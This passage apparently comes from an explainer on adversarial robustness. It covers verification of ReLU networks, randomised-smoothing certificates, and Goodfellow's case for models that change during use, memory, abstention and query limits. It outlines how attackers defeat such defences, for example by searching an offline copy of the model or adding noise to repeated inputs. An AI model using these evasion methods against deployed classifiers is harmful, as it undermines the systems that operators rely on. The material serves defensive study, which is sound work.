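This is easy for the earlier cat-or-dog classifier, whose score falls by at most 0.96 when each colour value changes by up to 8/255. A cat picture that scores 1.2 therefore scores at least 0.24 after any such change, so the classifier still calls it a cat. If each of the 3,072 colour values can move up or down by up to 8 whole steps, this one calculation covers $17^{3072}$ pictures, far too many to test one by one.

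Neural networks are harder because their units can switch on and off. Take a tiny network with one input *x* and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad \text{score} = 1.5 - h_1 - h_2$$

The network answers "yes" if the score is positive. Suppose "yes" is correct for every *x* from −3 to 3, and a developer wants to prove that the network makes no errors between −1 and 1.

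A quick method bounds each unit separately. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 1, so the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound does not settle the question, because it allows both units to be 1 at once, which can't happen. The developer can get an exact answer by treating two cases separately:

- If *x* is between 0 and 1, then $h_2$ is 0 and the score is 1.5 − *x*, which is at least 0.5.
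- If *x* is between −1 and 0, then $h_1$ is 0 and the score is 1.5 + *x*, which is also at least 0.5.

The score is positive in both cases, so the network has no failures between −1 and 1. At *x* = 2 its score is −0.5 and its answer is wrong. The proof is still valid, because 2 is outside the set it covers.

With *n* units that can each be on or off, there are up to $2^n$ cases, which is about a million for 20 units and about $10^{90}$ for 300. A verification program can skip many of these cases. It does not have to split on a unit that stays on throughout the set, and a quick bound can sometimes settle a large group of cases at once. Both shortcuts work better when the set is small. But no known verification program is fast on every network.

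### Certification with random noise

A developer can avoid analysing the network's units by using randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the inputs. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019, the developer makes many noisy copies of a picture, runs the original classifier on each, and takes the most common answer. The noise in each colour value comes from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. The whole procedure is a new classifier.

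Suppose that a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would get the answer "cat", and that *p* is above one half. Shifting the original picture also shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the two clouds overlap heavily when the shift is small, so the share of "cat" answers cannot fall quickly. It falls fastest when the classifier says "cat" on exactly one side of a flat boundary and the shift goes straight towards the other side. After a shift of length *t*, the share is therefore at least

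$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{t}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the bell-curve function from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. "Cat" remains the most common answer as long as this share is above one half, which holds for every shift shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For example, let *σ* be 0.25, with colour values scaled to between 0 and 1, and suppose the classifier labels 930 of 1,000 noisy copies "cat". The developer can then be about 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 90%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, the answer stays "cat" within a straight-line distance of 0.32. An attacker could cover that distance by changing one colour value by 82 steps out of 255, or all 3,072 values by about 1.5 steps each.

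A change of 8 steps in every colour value, the usual limit in searches on CIFAR-10, has a length of 1.74. To certify that distance with the same noise, *p* would have to be so close to 1 that the developer would need about 4 trillion noisy copies, all classified the same way. More noise would reduce the number of copies needed but make the pictures harder to classify. The method does not depend on the network's design, but it needs many runs per picture and leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

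Developers report the results of both methods as certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly and for which they can prove that no change within the stated distance alters the label. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, and a search gives an upper limit. If a developer can certify 50% of the pictures and a search breaks 30%, the true robust accuracy is between 50% and 70%.

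If a classifier labels an image correctly and is certified to keep that label for every input within a given distance, the image is a counterexample to the strong claim that every ordinary input has a misclassified neighbour. No later search can find a failure within that distance, provided that the changes don't alter the image's correct label. A successful exact proof would also rule out hidden backdoors within that distance, even those that no efficient search could find.

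Such a proof shows only that the model's answer for one picture stays the same under one kind of change, up to a certain size. The answer can still be wrong. A program that always answers "dog" would get a certificate for every picture, including pictures of cats. A certified model can also mislabel ordinary photographs, which is why Goodfellow thinks certified defences do not protect against a true worst case.

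### Models that change during use

Goodfellow argues that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" once an attacker has found a weak point. He proposes that models should change while people are using them. His example is a classifier that stores every input, classifies it normally the first time, and gives no answer if the same input comes back.

Giving the classifier a memory stops the test set attack, which got about 9,950 wrong answers from 10,000 submissions to the fixed CIFAR-10 classifier. An attacker who repeats the first mistake now gets one wrong answer and then only refusals. An attacker who keeps submitting new pictures gets about 200 wrong answers, as expected from the ordinary error rate. No fixed classifier that makes mistakes and must always answer can limit the attack in this way.

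If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, the classifier can give repeated inputs a random label instead of declining to classify them. With ten classes, the attacker then gets the label they want only a tenth of the time.

An attacker can get around the memory by adding a little noise to each copy so that no two are identical. The developer can respond by rejecting near matches as well. Goodfellow leaves open which side would win.

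An attacker with a copy of the model can defeat the memory. They test pictures on the copy until they have 10,000 different ones that the model gets wrong, then submit each one once. None of these pictures is already in the memory when it is submitted, so the error rate is 100%.

A systematic error can have a similar effect without a copy. An attacker who knows that the model misses most ships in fog can keep submitting new photographs of such ships.

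Goodfellow presents the memorising classifier as a demonstration and considers it impractical. He hopes a better version would change its decisions unpredictably, so that an attacker's copy would soon be out of date. It could change only so much, since it must stay accurate on ordinary inputs. He expects it would also have to decline to classify inputs near the boundary between two labels, and rely on people to supply the true labels of suspicious ones.

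Changing a model during use also makes it harder to test, because a test score or proof for one version may not hold after the next update. Developers freeze models partly because further training can ruin them, and a frozen model stays the same as the one they evaluated. Goodfellow acknowledges that nobody could yet verify in advance that a training method would keep producing reliable updates.

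### The costs of abstaining and limiting queries

A model that declines to answer leaves the decision to someone or something else. Goodfellow thinks a spam filter could treat every declined message as spam. But legitimate emails repeat too. If a school sends the same notice to 1,000 parents, a filter that checks each copy would classify the first and decline the other 999, so nearly all the parents would find the notice in their spam folder or miss it. Some systems cannot decline, because they have to act whether or not the model answers.

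Even without repeats, a classifier that declines on uncertain inputs can reject acceptable ones, as the injury filter did when it blocked a quarter of the harmless continuations. Declining also doesn't prevent confident mistakes, such as KataGo's in the ring games.

Developers can also limit how many queries each user may make. An attacker limited to 10 pictures has an 18% chance of finding a mistake in a model with a 2% error rate. Five accounts allow 50 pictures and raise the chance to 64%. The limit works only if opening more accounts is difficult, and it inconveniences honest users who have thousands of pictures to classify. It has no effect on a search that the attacker runs on their own copy of the model. For a fixed model, a limit only delays the attacker. Goodfellow recommends combining it with a changing model, so that updates can remove weaknesses faster than attackers find them.

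### Fewer errors or a moving target

Goodfellow's co-authors advise reducing ordinary errors or their total volume. Goodfellow instead proposes models that change, because an attacker with enough attempts needs to find only one error.

His argument holds when failed attempts have no consequences, but not when they are risky. Suppose a guard arrests an intruder after half of all failed attempts to fool a face recognition system, and each attempt succeeds 2% of the time. The intruder then has about a 4% chance of getting in before being arrested. If the success rate per attempt falls to 0.2%, the chance of getting in falls to about 0.4%. Goodfellow accepts that low error rates deter attackers in such cases, unless the attackers have a copy of the system.

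Whether the attacker can reuse the same input also matters. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who illegally stream boxing matches and crop or refilm the video to evade automatic detection. Each match is new, so a memory of earlier videos would be little help, but a detector that made fewer errors on cropped videos would catch more of them. A memory would be more useful against a faked photograph, which stays the same as it spreads. Where nobody is attacking, as with driverless taxis and school buses, the only task is to reduce errors, and a defence against deliberate repetition adds nothing.

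The Go experiments partly support both positions. Repairs made the ring attack less reliable, especially when KataGo searched more, but each frozen version still lost many games to a newly trained attacker. Because repairing a known weakness took much less compute than finding a new one, Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program while attackers are still learning to exploit it. The developer would have to notice the attack in time and still search each updated version for new failures.
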